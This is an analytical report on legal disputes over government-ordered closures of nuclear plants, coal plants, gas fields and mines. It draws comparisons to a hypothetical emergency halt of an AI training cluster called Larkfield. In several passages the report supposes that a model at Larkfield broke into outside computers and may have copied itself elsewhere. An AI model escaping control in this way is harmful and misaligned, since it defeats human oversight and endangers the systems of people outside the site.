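Germany passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. It limited how much more electricity each plant could produce, based on an operating life of about 32 years, and let companies transfer unused amounts to newer plants. In late 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of twelve years. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami hit the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted.

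Three days later the German government announced a three-month moratorium for the oldest reactors. The states supervise nuclear plants, so they had to issue the orders. On 18 March Hesse's environment ministry told the energy company RWE to stop the Biblis A reactor for three months. It also barred RWE from restarting Biblis B, which was offline for maintenance. A commission of reactor experts would reassess the risks during the moratorium. The states acted without consulting the companies or relying on independent safety advice, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*.

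RWE sued on 1 April. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled both orders unlawful. Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of a later inquiry by the state parliament, gives the court's two independent grounds:

- The ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing.
- The legal conditions for such an order were not met, the ministry had not used its discretion properly, and the shutdown was disproportionate.

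The ministry had relied on a power to act against breaches of a plant's licence or dangers from radiation. The tsunami in Japan was poor evidence that a plant on the Rhine had breached its licence or posed a radiation danger. The inquiry also noted that the final draft of the order contained no safety reasoning of its own.

In December 2013 the Federal Administrative Court refused to let Hesse appeal. The missing hearing was enough to make the orders unlawful, so the federal judges did not examine the other faults.

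Hesse could easily have avoided that mistake. Officials discussed a hearing while drafting the order, and they had several days to ask RWE for comments. German law also allows an authority to hold a missed hearing while a court case is under way, but Hesse never did. The government at Larkfield would have a better excuse for acting before a hearing, but it would still have no excuse for failing to hold one afterwards.

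Neither RWE nor EnBW is known to have won damages for the unlawful three-month moratorium before a wider settlement in 2021 ended the companies' lawsuits. RWE had sued promptly, and in 2014 it claimed about €235 million from Hesse and the federal government. EnBW claimed €261 million over its own reactors and lost. According to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*, the judge held that EnBW should have used every legal means at once to prevent the loss. In April 2011, EnBW had publicly doubted that the moratorium was lawful but said in the same press release that it would not go to court.

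RWE would also have had to show how much of its loss the orders had caused. Biblis B was due to stay offline until 22 May anyway, and Biblis A was due for a long refit from 17 June. Larkfield's owner would likewise have to subtract losses from any downtime it had already planned for the month of the halt, such as to replace chips or rebuild the cooling system.

### The phase-out law in court

In July 2011 parliament withdrew the twelve-year extension and set a closing date for every reactor. Eight lost the right to produce electricity when the law took effect in August, and the rest had to close in stages by the end of 2022. RWE, E.ON and Vattenfall challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court.

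In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the country's nuclear phase-out law. It held that the closures were not an expropriation, because under Germany's constitution the state expropriates property only if it acquires the property for itself or for somebody else. Investment treaties usually have no such requirement, so a tribunal could treat a permanent closure as an indirect expropriation. A German court would probably classify most halts at Larkfield as regulation too, although it might require compensation if the burden were disproportionate.

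The companies complained that Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors. The court largely accepted this but ruled that parliament could still change its mind in response to a shift in how people saw a known danger. A nuclear disaster is extremely unlikely but could do enormous damage, so whether to accept the risk depends heavily on political judgement and public consent. Many of the worst fears about AI also concern unlikely disasters with enormous consequences, so a government could make a similar argument.

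But the court warned that a shift in public opinion would often not justify a sudden change of policy that devalued protected investments. It also relied on parliament's authority to decide whether a high-risk technology should be legal at all. Hesse's ministry lacked that authority when it issued the Biblis orders, and could order a shutdown only if specific conditions were met. If a shutdown law required evidence of danger at a particular site, ministers would risk a legal challenge by using it to halt every large cluster after an accident at one.

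The court also rejected the objection that reactors just across the border would still expose Germans to nuclear risk. It held that a measure only has to help reduce the danger at home. On that reasoning, the British government's similar objection to an AI kill switch might be a reason not to adopt the power, but it would not make using it unlawful.

Parliament could cancel the 2010 extension without paying for the lost years. The extension was very large, at more than 1,800 terawatt-hours of electricity, but it was a political gift that the companies had not paid for with investments of their own. They had also had only a few months in which to rely on it. But the court found two faults in the law:

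- **Electricity promised in 2002.** Vattenfall and RWE could not use all of their remaining amounts before their plants closed. Vattenfall would lose about 46 terawatt-hours, roughly 30 per cent of its original allocation, while E.ON and EnBW had capacity to spare.
- **Money spent because of the extension.** Companies could expect a settlement for investments they had made between 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium.

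The first fault came partly from parliament's treatment of Vattenfall's Krümmel reactor, which it had put in the group that closed immediately. Nobody had identified a specific safety problem there, and Krümmel was the only reactor that fell well short of the promised 32 years. The court therefore saw no good reason to treat its owners worse than their competitors. Larkfield's owner could cite this finding if Northmoor stayed open.

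The court left the closing dates in force and gave parliament until June 2018 to correct the law, so the state could keep the safety measure while it worked out whom to pay.

### What did the arbitration add?

Vattenfall had also gone to ICSID in 2012 under the Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral agreement that protects energy investments. It claimed €4.7 billion over its shares in the Krümmel and Brunsbüttel plants, according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*. In a preliminary ruling in 2018, the tribunal rejected Germany's argument that EU law barred the claim. But UNCTAD records that the case ended before the tribunal decided whether the phase-out had breached the treaty.

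The domestic courts had a clearer effect. After the 2016 judgment, parliament passed a law that provided up to €1 billion, but the companies would not have known the exact sums until 2023. In 2020 the Constitutional Court found this law inadequate as well, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. The government then negotiated with all four companies and announced a deal in March 2021:

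| Company | Payment |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1.425 billion |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

The companies agreed to drop every pending case, including the one at ICSID, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out* called the deal "a conservative implementation of the court decisions in Germany".

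RWE's payment supports that description. As a German company suing its own state, RWE had no treaty claim, but it still received €880 million. The deal also paid RWE and Vattenfall the same rate, about €33 per megawatt-hour, for electricity they could no longer generate. Vattenfall received more mainly because it had lost more generation, with no obvious bonus for having gone to arbitration.

The ICSID case may still have raised the price for everyone or made the government keener to settle. Clean Energy Wire reported that Jochen Flasbarth, a senior environment ministry official, said the deal cost far less than the sum in dispute at the tribunal. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, about 30 per cent of the €4.7 billion it had claimed. This comparison makes the deal look slightly better for the government than it was, because claimants often ask for much more than they expect to win. Without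 records of the negotiations, outsiders cannot tell how much the arbitration was worth to Vattenfall. The payment is not a measure of what a tribunal would award for a safety shutdown, and critics of investment arbitration should not cite it as one.

### Dutch coal plants

The Netherlands gave its coal plants much more time. In October 2017 the new coalition promised to close them by 2030, and a December 2019 law banned generating electricity from coal. The most efficient plants had ten years to stop or switch fuel, while RWE's older Amer plant had five. The state offered these owners no money, and the minister described the transition periods as compensation in kind.

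The Dutch government treated the Hemweg plant in Amsterdam differently. Hemweg had to stop burning coal almost immediately, and the state paid its owner, again Vattenfall, €52.5 million instead of giving it time to adjust. A government that closed Larkfield permanently overnight would be in the same position.

The German companies RWE and Uniper sued over their plants, claiming €1.4 billion and €1 billion respectively, according to SOMO's *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper*. In 2021 both also brought claims at ICSID under the Energy Charter Treaty. The Netherlands took the unusual step of asking German courts to declare the arbitrations inadmissible, arguing that EU law does not allow an investor from one member state to take another to arbitration under the treaty.

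A court in Cologne agreed in 2022, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2023. RWE then dropped its case with the Dutch government's consent, according to IISD's *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued* (2024). Uniper had already withdrawn its claim as a condition of its rescue by the German state. The tribunal did not order RWE to pay the Netherlands' legal costs because it thought that would be unfair, according to LexisNexis' *RWE’s €1.4bn ICSID ECT claim against the Netherlands discontinued* (2024).

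These rulings weaken the position of a German or French owner of a data centre in the Netherlands, but would not directly affect an owner from Singapore or Switzerland. The *Vattenfall* tribunal had rejected the same objection in a dispute within the EU, so the practical danger for an EU investor is that it may win the arbitration and then be unable to collect the money in Europe.

The companies also brought claims in the Dutch courts, and the district court in The Hague dismissed them in November 2022. According to Insurance Journal (2022), the court found that the government had acted in good faith to cut emissions, that the companies could have expected such a measure, and that they had been given time to adjust. The appeal court agreed in June 2025.

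Gerechtshof Den Haag's *Arrest van 24 juni 2025* (2025), the appeal judgment on the Amer plant, applied the property clause of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. A state must normally pay compensation if it deprives somebody of property, but if it only regulates the use of property, the lack of compensation is just one factor in that balance.

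Amer opened as a coal plant in 1993, but by 2025 it ran entirely on biomass, after a conversion that the state supported with €2.3 billion. RWE argued that the plant would be worthless once its biomass subsidy ended in 2027, because it could not go back to coal. The Hague Court of Appeal replied that the loss would result mainly from the end of the subsidy. Even if Amer had to close in 2027, it would have operated for 34 years of a technical life ending in 2033, so the court considered the interference moderate at most. The court also rejected Uniper's appeal that day.

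A court could not apply that reasoning as easily to a year-old cluster. But a permanent ban on training at Larkfield would resemble the Dutch law if the site could still run finished models, because the owner would lose one use of the asset but keep an asset that was still useful.

RWE's parallel cases also show why an owner should plan its lawsuits carefully. Some treaties have a "fork in the road" clause, under which an investor that takes a dispute to the local courts may lose the right to arbitrate it. GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE Uniper damages for coal phase out* (2022) suggested that RWE might have this problem. But EnBW lost in Germany because it had not gone to court quickly. Larkfield's owner might avoid both problems if the local subsidiary asked a court only to lift the halt and the foreign parent claimed treaty damages separately. Many tribunals apply fork-in-the-road clauses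 only when the two cases have the same parties and legal basis.

### Coal mines in Alberta, a power plant in Lünen

In 2015 the Canadian province of Alberta announced that it would end pollution from coal power by 2030. The next year it agreed to pay three power companies about C$1.36 billion over fourteen years. Westmoreland, an American company whose Alberta mines supplied some of their plants, got nothing. It filed a NAFTA claim in 2018 for about C$470 million and alleged that the province had favoured Canadian companies.

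Westmoreland then went bankrupt, and its creditors moved the mines to a new company, which took over the claim. In 2022 a tribunal dismissed the case because the new company had not owned the mines when Alberta made its decisions. The original company tried again but lost in 2024 because it had missed NAFTA's three-year deadline. Neither tribunal decided whether Alberta should have paid the mines' owner as well as the power companies.

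A long halt could easily bankrupt an AI company with heavy debts, so its lenders could realistically repeat Westmoreland's mistake. If Larkfield's lenders took over the site through a new company, that company might not be able to sue over a halt the government had ordered earlier. The lenders would need to preserve the old owner's claim or check whether their loans gave them a claim of their own.

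Compensating some companies can also lead the others to bring claims. If a government paid Larkfield's owner after a halt but not the developers who rented chips there, the developers might claim discrimination. But a tribunal could reasonably distinguish them from the owner, as it could distinguish a coal supplier from the owner of a power plant.

The Swiss public utility AET has a better chance of a ruling on the merits because Switzerland is outside the EU, so Germany cannot use the objection that ended RWE's case against the Netherlands. AET owns about 15 per cent of a coal plant that opened in Lünen, Germany, in 2013. Under its 2020 coal exit law, Germany held a series of auctions that offered hard-coal plants money to close early. Plants still open afterwards would eventually have to close without payment. AET started an ICSID case in 2023, seeking about €85 million, and no award is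 publicly known. Germany dealt with its largest lignite companies separately, by contract.

### Earthquakes in Groningen

Gas extraction in the Dutch province of Groningen caused earthquakes that damaged tens of thousands of buildings. The strongest, in 2012, had a magnitude of 3.6. The government cut production repeatedly and announced in 2018 that it would end extraction by 2030. It stopped regular production earlier, in October 2023, and permanently closed the field by law in April 2024.

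Shell and ExxonMobil each own half of the field's operator, NAM. In a 2018 agreement with the state, they gave up any claim for the gas that would stay in the ground. But the parties have continued to dispute other costs, especially the state's charges to NAM for repairing and strengthening houses. Tweede Kamer's *Gaswinning* (2025), a letter from ministers to parliament, describes an arbitration between the state and the two shareholders about winding down production. In February 2025 the arbitrators ordered the state to hand over detailed data on the compensation it had paid for individual buildings, though they relaxed parts of the order three months later. The ministers told parliament that this would not affect residents' compensation.

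That arbitration is based on contracts, but ExxonMobil also brought a treaty claim in 2024, through a Belgian subsidiary, at ICSID under the Energy Charter Treaty. It has not published the amount it wants, and no award is known. Belgium and the Netherlands are both EU members, so the claim faces the same objection that defeated RWE.

The dispute over charges has also reached the ordinary courts. In June 2026 a court in Groningen ruled that NAM does not currently have to contribute to the state's payments for the lost value of unsold homes (NL Times, *Court orders new decision on compensation from oil company in Groningen earthquake*, 2026). If a government wanted to charge Larkfield's owner for cleaning up after the breakout, the Groningen dispute suggests that it should first settle who pays for what, although even a signed agreement may not prevent years of litigation.

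### How far does the comparison go?

| Closure | Notice | Evidence of danger | Compensation offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis order, 2011 | A few days | Accident in Japan; nothing new about Biblis | None | Order unlawful; no known damages |
| German phase-out law, 2011 | None for eight reactors; up to 11 years for the rest | Known risk that parliament reassessed | None at first | €2.4 billion settlement with four companies |
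| RWE and Uniper, Netherlands | 5 to 10 years | Climate change | Time, no money | Treaty claims withdrawn; lost in Dutch courts |
| Westmoreland, Canada | About 14 years | Climate change and air pollution | C$1.36 billion, but only to power companies | Dismissed without a ruling on the merits |
| AET, Germany | About a decade | Climate change | Auctions for early closure | No known award |
| Groningen | About 5 years | Earthquakes and damaged homes | 2018 agreement with the shareholders | Several disputes; no known treaty award |

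Most of these governments planned the closures over years, which gave owners time to recover their investments, convert plants and negotiate. The Dutch courts relied on that time when they refused compensation. An emergency order gives owners no such time, so the Dutch judgments offer little support for a sudden and permanent closure at Larkfield. They are more relevant later, when the danger has passed and parliament is deciding whether to allow large training clusters at all.

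The energy plants also had long operating records. Regulators had licensed and inspected the German reactors for decades, and the 2002 law stated how much electricity each could still produce, so a court could calculate what Vattenfall had lost. Larkfield has no such allowance, and no regulator has promised it a set number of operating years or amount of computation. This weakens the owner's case, because it has fewer promises to rely on, and the government's, because officials would have no history of safe and unsafe operation to justify singling out the site.

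Larkfield's government would have stronger evidence of danger than Germany's did. No German reactor had failed in March 2011, whereas a model at Larkfield has broken into outside computers. In its advice to data-centre investors, Quinn Emanuel similarly distinguishes a non-discriminatory pause based on evidence and due process from a targeted reversal of a permit. The Biblis order failed on both evidence and process.

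Stopping a reactor or a gas field also reduces the danger more reliably than shutting down an AI facility. If the model has already copied itself elsewhere, switching off Larkfield may achieve much less, and the owner would argue this. The government could answer that a halt still removes the largest source of computing power and preserves the evidence, but it would need to keep checking whether that was true.

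The Energy Charter Treaty, on which the European cases were based, would seldom help the owner of an AI facility because it covers investments in the energy sector, not data centres. A foreign-owned power station built to supply Larkfield might qualify, however, so an order that stopped the chips could lead to a claim from the station's owner even if the owner of the chips had no treaty to rely on. The Netherlands and Germany have both left the treaty, and there it continues to protect only investments made before they left, for up to twenty years.

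## What happened when states banned mining or drilling?

Most of the energy companies in the last group of disputes were running plants that governments had licensed long before. The mining and drilling companies had usually found gold, silver, oil or gas but still needed at least one permit to extract it, and the missing permit decided many of the cases. States mostly won when they had only refused a permission they had never promised. They did worse when they took back something they had already granted, or kept changing their minds.

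### Peru takes back a decree

In 2004 Bear Creek, a Canadian company, found signs of a large silver deposit at Santa Ana in southern Peru. The site is within 50 kilometres of the border, where foreigners can own mining rights only if the government declares a public necessity. Bear Creek obtained that declaration in 2007 through Supreme Decree 083. It had not yet received environmental approval or built the mine.

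Protests against mining spread through the region in 2011 and turned deadly. That June the government issued Supreme Decree 032, which withdrew the declaration and ended the project. Bear Creek complained that it had received no notice or chance to be heard, according to Engineering News' *Week-long hearings over Bear Creek’s Santa Ana arbitration claim get under way*. The company claimed $522 million under Peru's trade agreement with Canada (IISD's *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2018)).

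In ICSID's *Bear Creek Mining Corporation v. Republic of Perú* (2017), the tribunal found that neither the unrest nor the company's use of a Peruvian employee to acquire the concessions justified the new decree. A majority also found that Bear Creek had met every legal requirement for consulting local people, according to Mining Weekly's *Bear Creek wins C$30.4m award in international arbitration against Peru* (2017). The decree was therefore an unlawful expropriation.

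The company recovered only what it had spent, about $18 million, plus interest and costs. The tribunal refused to award lost profits because the mine had never operated and might never have won local support. IISD's *Canadian mining company awarded sunk costs only in compensation for Peruvian expropriation* adds that one arbitrator would have reduced the award because the company had contributed to the unrest.

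### Colombia's moving boundary

Eco Oro, another Canadian company, began work on the Angostura gold deposit in Colombia in the 1990s and signed a concession contract for the area in 2007. It says it invested more than $250 million. The contract covered exploration and mining, but Eco Oro could not mine until the authorities had approved its works plan and granted an environmental licence.

Part of the concession lay in or near the Santurbán páramo, a high-mountain wetland. Páramos absorb water from the air and release it slowly, and they supply about 70 per cent of Colombia's water. Santurbán supplies about 2.5 million people. Mining can dry out a páramo, and the damage is generally irreversible.

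In 2010 Colombia banned mining in páramos and rejected Eco Oro's plan for an open pit, so the company turned to an underground mine. It then spent years trying to find out where the páramo began:

- **December 2014.** The environment ministry published an official boundary that overlapped more than half of the concession. Exceptions to the ban still protected some existing projects.
- **February 2016.** The Constitutional Court struck down the exceptions. On the day the court announced this, President Santos encouraged Eco Oro to apply for its licence so that he could present the mine as a success story.
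- **August 2016.** The mining agency extended the concession, but only outside the part of the páramo reserved for preservation.
- **2017.** The Constitutional Court struck down the boundary itself, because the ministry had not consulted local people properly. It gave the ministry a year to draw a new one.
- **2018 and 2019.** The ministry missed the deadline and asked for eight more months. The mining agency refused to give Eco Oro more time and ordered it to submit its plans within 30 days. In March 2019 the company gave up the concession.

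Eco Oro claimed $696 million under Colombia's trade agreement with Canada. The three arbitrators split in different ways on different questions, and only the tribunal's president, Juliet Blanch, was in the majority each time. That partly explains why the result can look like a compromise.

### How can a lawful ban be unfair?

ICSID's *Decision on Jurisdiction, Liability and Directions on Quantum* (2021) accepted that Eco Oro had lost something valuable enough to be expropriated. The company had only a small chance of getting a licence, but it did have one, since other miners had obtained licences in páramos. The concession was worthless without any right to mine.

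The treaty had an annex on police powers, similar to the American one. A majority held that the ban was non-discriminatory and that Colombia had adopted it in good faith to protect the environment. The ban affected about 65 mining titles, some locally owned. The majority said such a ban could be an expropriation only in an extreme case, which would require more than "a bureaucratic muddle or State inefficiency".

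Eco Oro argued that the state could easily have moved the line, because its deposit took up only 0.09 per cent of the mapped páramo. The tribunal answered that redrawing the map for one company would have meant abandoning the method used for everyone else. A government that halted every cluster training a certain kind of model could use the same argument against an owner who wanted an exception. The tribunal also relied on the precautionary principle, which allows a state facing serious or irreversible damage to act without full scientific certainty.

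The claim for unfair treatment concerned how officials behaved around the ban. Ministers praised and supported the project while other parts of the state were trying to protect the land under it. The mining agency told Eco Oro that it could not explore the páramo's "restoration" zone under one of its titles but could under another. The government demanded plans for a mine before it could say where mining was legal. Illegal miners also moved into the area with mercury and explosives, and the tribunal saw no evidence that the state had done much to stop them.

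A different majority called this "arbitrary vacillation and inaction" and held that it fell below the minimum standard of treatment, without needing to find bad faith. IISD's *Majority in Eco Oro v. Colombia finds violation of minimum standard* (2021) notes that the majority also relied on Eco Oro's legitimate expectations. This is the least convincing part of the decision. In the expropriation analysis, the tribunal had treated the ministers' encouragement as general support that Eco Oro should have checked before relying on it. In the minimum standard analysis, the majority found that the same encouragement had helped create an expectation that Eco Oro could mine the entire concession.

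The finding about delay is much stronger, because Colombia's own highest court had ordered the ministry to set the boundary and the ministry had not done it.

### The exception that did not save money

Colombia had another defence in Article 2201(3), which provided that nothing in the treaty prevented a state from "adopting or enforcing measures necessary" to protect life, health or exhaustible natural resources. This applied only if the measures were not arbitrary, unjustifiably discriminatory or a disguised restriction on trade or investment.

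The tribunal held that this clause let Colombia keep its ban but did not exempt it from paying compensation. The police powers annex stated that certain measures were not expropriation, so the treaty's drafters evidently knew how to exclude liability when they wanted to. Colombia had not explained why it could not protect the páramo while compensating investors. The *Bear Creek* tribunal had read an identical clause the same way.

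Canada, the other party to the treaty, disagreed. It told the tribunal that a measure meeting the conditions of Article 2201(3) did not violate the treaty, so no compensation was due. Canada's reading is more natural. Like many newer treaties, this one did not let tribunals order a state to lift a ban, so under the majority's reading the exception has almost no effect.

The tribunal could have rejected the defence on the narrower ground that, while banning mining in a páramo may be necessary to protect it, failing for years to define its boundaries did not help protect it. A government might be able to use such a clause to defend halting Larkfield, at least before a tribunal that agreed with Canada, but it would struggle to defend going a year without reviewing the halt.

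### A breach worth nothing

Three years later, ICSID's *Award on Damages* (2024) gave Eco Oro no money. The company had argued that the 2014 boundary and the 2016 decision to enforce it destroyed the mine's value, but the tribunal had found those measures lawful, and a state does not owe damages for harm caused by its lawful acts. The unfair conduct had deprived Eco Oro only of the chance to apply for a licence over what remained of the concession.

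The tribunal had asked Eco Oro to value that chance, but the company argued for the full market value of the concession, based on the prices buyers had paid for three neighbouring projects. The majority found that it had no basis for estimating either the likelihood of a licence or the value of the lost chance. *Republic of Colombia Achieves Third Victory in Paramos Mining Ban Dispute* (2024), by Latham & Watkins, the firm that defended Colombia, describes the finding more simply as a failure to prove that the company would have got the licence.

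In its application to annul the award, Eco Oro (2025) called this reasoning circular, because Colombia breached the treaty partly by never drawing the boundary and then owed nothing partly because the loss could not be calculated without one. The majority had admitted that Colombia might be benefiting from its own failure. Eco Oro also argues that the neighbouring sales did measure the lost chance, since their prices already reflected the risk of not getting a licence. ICSID published the application in February 2026, according to Mealey's *Mining Company Seeks Annulment Of No-Damages ICSID Award Against Colombia* (2026), and no ruling on it is known.

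Two other Canadian companies, Red Eagle and Galway Gold (now Montauk), challenged the same ban and lost in 2024. Agencia Nacional de Defensa Jurídica del Estado (2024), Colombia's legal defence agency, reported that the Galway tribunal found no expropriation, no legitimate expectation that Colombia would leave the páramos unprotected, and nothing manifestly arbitrary. The agency argued that the two rulings also cleared Colombia of Eco Oro's accusations, according to *World Bank tribunal rules against Canadian miner in legal dispute with Colombia*. The rulings suggest that Eco Oro's partial win was unusual, but they don't fully clear Colombia in that case, because Eco Oro had its own history with officials.

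### Projects without the last permit

Pac Rim spent years exploring for gold at El Dorado in El Salvador and applied for a concession to mine it. In 2008 the country's president said he opposed new mining permits, and the government granted none. The company claimed about $250 million. In 2016 the tribunal rejected the remaining claims, which were brought under El Salvador's investment law, because Pac Rim had never completed its application. Salvadoran law required applicants to own the surface land or have its owners' permission, and Pac Rim met this requirement for only a small part of the area. It therefore had no right to a concession and could not claim compensation for being denied one. The tribunal ordered Pac Rim to pay $8 million towards El Salvador's legal costs.

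Lone Pine, an American company, had an interest in a licence to explore for gas beneath the St Lawrence River in Quebec. In 2011 the province passed a law cancelling all gas exploration licences under the river without compensation. Lone Pine claimed about $119 million under NAFTA. In 2022 the tribunal dismissed the case, accepting that the law was a legitimate measure to protect the river. This is an important win for states because Quebec, like Peru, had withdrawn a right it had already granted. But unlike Peru, which issued a decree during a crisis to end one company's project, Quebec passed a general law after studying the river.

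Gabriel Resources had a mining licence for a huge gold deposit at Roșia Montană in Romania, but never received the environmental permit. After mass protests in 2013, parliament rejected a special law to allow the project. The company claimed billions of dollars, arguing that politicians had taken over what should have been a technical decision. The tribunal rejected the claim by a majority in 2024. Gabriel applied for annulment, and the annulment committee refused to suspend an order that the investors pay Romania about $10 million in costs, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Mining Investors' Request For Stay Of $10M Award To Romania* (2025).

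Infinito Gold did slightly better against Costa Rica but also received no money. Costa Rican courts had cancelled its concession for the Crucitas gold mine, with the final ruling in 2011, because the government had granted it unlawfully. Officials then enforced a new ban on open-pit mining against the company, which prevented it from applying again. In 2021 a tribunal found this use of the ban unfair, but awarded none of the roughly $320 million claimed because nobody could show that a new application would have succeeded. The *Eco Oro* tribunal cited this decision when it took the same approach.

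### An oil field in the Adriatic

Rockhopper, a British oil company, wanted to produce oil from the Ombrina Mare field off Italy's Adriatic coast. It received environmental approval in August 2015. A few months later parliament restored a ban on new drilling within 12 nautical miles of the shore, and in early 2016 the ministry refused the production concession.

The tribunal held in 2022 that Rockhopper already had a right to the concession, because Italian law required the government to grant it once the environmental approval was in place. It found that refusing the concession was therefore a direct expropriation, and ordered Italy to pay about €190 million plus interest. Unlike Pac Rim, Rockhopper had completed the important steps and was only waiting for the government to issue the concession.

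In June 2025 an ICSID committee annulled the award because one of the arbitrators had failed to disclose past criminal proceedings against him in Italy, which meant the tribunal had not been properly constituted. This reason had nothing to do with drilling. Rockhopper has since resubmitted its claim. The case is no longer a precedent for either side, though lawyers for investors will probably keep using its reasoning.

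### A running mine and a cancelled permission

The Cobre Panamá copper mine is much more like Larkfield than any of these projects. First Quantum, a Canadian company, spent about $10 billion on it. The mine started exporting in 2019 and came to account for around 5 per cent of Panama's economy. Panama's supreme court had ruled the original contract unconstitutional, so in October 2023 the government signed a new one. Huge protests followed. In November the court struck down the new contract too, and the president ordered the mine to close.

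First Quantum began arbitration and said it would seek at least $20 billion. In March 2025 it agreed to drop one case based on its contract and suspend another based on Canada's treaty with Panama, so that the two sides could negotiate. No award is known.

Panama could not escape liability just by showing that its judges ordered the closure, because international law treats a court as part of the state. Its better argument is that First Quantum kept investing under a contract it knew was legally doubtful. The company would reply that the government approved the contract, collected the royalties and then signed a replacement. Larkfield's owner might face the same dispute if ministers encouraged it to build a cluster and a court then struck down the planning permission.

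Britain is already defending a claim about a permission that a court cancelled. In December 2022 the government approved a new coal mine near Whitehaven in Cumbria, and opponents challenged the approval in court. After the 2024 election the new government stopped defending it, and that September the High Court cancelled it because the government had not properly assessed the emissions from burning the coal. In 2025 the project's investors took Britain to ICSID. They are using a Singapore holding company to claim under Britain's 1975 treaty with Singapore, a route that an American owner of a British Larkfield might also use.

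The Whitehaven claim looks fairly weak on the merits. Nobody had built the mine, and anyone who receives planning permission in England knows that opponents can challenge it. But a ruling that the tribunal can hear the claim would matter a lot to data-centre owners considering the same structure.

### What separated the winners from the losers?

| Dispute | What the investor had | Result | Money |
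|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Creek v. Peru | Decree allowing ownership; no environmental approval | Expropriation | About $18 million plus interest and costs |
| Rockhopper v. Italy | Environmental approval; concession due | Expropriation, then annulled | About €190 million, no longer payable |
| Eco Oro v. Colombia | Concession; no environmental licence | Unfair treatment | None |
| Infinito v. Costa Rica | Concession that courts had cancelled | Unfair treatment | None |
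| Pac Rim v. El Salvador | Exploration licences; incomplete application | State won | $8 million to the state |
| Lone Pine v. Canada | Interest in an exploration licence | State won | No damages |
| Gabriel v. Romania | Mining licence; no environmental permit | State won | About $10 million to the state |
| First Quantum v. Panama | Running mine; contract struck down | Suspended in 2025 | At least $20 billion sought |
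| Whitehaven investors v. UK | Planning permission that a court cancelled | Pending | Not public |

The investor's rights explain more of these results than any other factor, but not all of them. Peru and Quebec both withdrew rights they had granted, but only Peru had to pay. Quebec's general law with a recorded reason helped it, while Peru's defense suffered because it had issued a sudden decree without a hearing. Eco Oro and Gabriel both lacked an environmental permit, but only Eco Oro proved a breach, probably because Colombia had made contradictory decisions. Treaty wording also mattered. The police powers annex protected Colombia from the expropriation claim, but the general exception did not protect it from the unfair treatment claim.

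Larkfield has its permits, its chips are running and its customers are paying. Its owner would not have to persuade a tribunal that a regulator would probably have approved the project, as Eco Oro and Infinito tried and failed to do. It could show its rental contracts and last month's income. The states' wins over unfinished mines are therefore poor evidence that a government could halt a working cluster without paying compensation.

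These mining cases would be more relevant if governments began to license large training runs one at a time. Refusing permission for the next run at Larkfield would then resemble *Pac Rim* or *Gabriel*, while stopping a run that regulators had already approved would be closer to *Bear Creek*. Britain has no such licences today, so a minister there could not defend a halt by pointing to a missing permit.

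The damages award in *Eco Oro* would still help a government that had halted Larkfield lawfully and then handled the halt badly. The government should not have to pay for the time a competent investigation would have taken anyway. Suppose such an investigation needed three months and officials took fifteen. The owner could claim for the extra twelve. If Larkfield's chips were new and aged at the rate assumed earlier, those twelve months would account for about a third of the chips' lifetime earnings.

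## Do national security exceptions cover an AI emergency?

In *Eco Oro*, a general exception let Colombia keep its mining ban but did not excuse it from paying compensation. By contrast, a state that successfully relies on an essential security exception will usually owe nothing. These exceptions permit measures that a state needs, or considers it needs, to protect its security. But many treaties have no such exception, and some exceptions cover little beyond war, weapons and international crises. An AI accident involving no hostile state fits some of them much better than others.

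### Who decides what security requires?

Saliba (2024) points out in *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors* that only a minority of bilateral investment treaties contain a security exception, though many American ones do. Whether an exception covers an AI emergency depends heavily on its wording.

The United States' treaty with Argentina permits measures "necessary for" the protection of a state's essential security interests. A tribunal can review whether a measure was necessary and may disagree with the government. The 2008 US-Rwanda treaty and the CPTPP, the Pacific trade agreement, instead permit measures that a state "considers necessary". Lawyers call such clauses self-judging because they leave the judgement to the state.

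A self-judging clause still requires good faith. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel applied similar wording to Russia's limits on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. The panel asked whether the limits were at least plausible as a way to protect Russia's security, and accepted that they were. Investment tribunals do not have to follow that ruling, but it suggests how light the review can be. A minister who halted Larkfield on the advisers' word would pass even if the advisers turned out to be wrong, but one who used the breakout as an excuse to help a domestic competitor should fail if the owner could prove it.

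If the treaty has no security clause, the state has to rely on the police powers doctrine or on the defence of necessity in general international law. An owner with a choice of treaties would therefore look for one without a security clause.

### One satellite contract, two rulings

In 2005 Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders, agreed to lease capacity on two satellites from Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. Devas planned to sell broadband and video services. The contract let it use S-band spectrum, a range of radio frequencies that the armed forces also wanted. In February 2011 a cabinet committee decided to annul the contract. The government said it needed the spectrum for defence and paramilitary forces, but also for railways, public utilities and other social purposes.

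Two groups of shareholders brought separate claims. The Mauritian investors in *Devas v. India* relied on a treaty that protected India's right to take action "directed to" its essential security interests. This wording is easier to satisfy than "necessary", and the tribunal gave India considerable deference. But it did not accept that trains and public utilities were security matters. By a majority, it attributed 60 per cent of India's decision to security, roughly the share of the spectrum that it thought the military needed. India had to compensate the investors for expropriating the other 40 per cent. In 2020 the tribunal awarded them about $111 million plus interest. Without the reduction, it would have been about $278 million.

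Deutsche Telekom owned about a fifth of Devas and sued under India's treaty with Germany, which allowed restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for essential security. White & Case note that the tribunal rejected India's security defence entirely. India had mixed military needs with civilian ones and had not shown that it had to annul the contract to meet the military needs. The tribunal found a breach of fair and equitable treatment and later awarded about $93 million plus interest.

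The different wording explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. India's decision had mixed motives, and one tribunal split it into parts while the other expected India to justify the whole decision.

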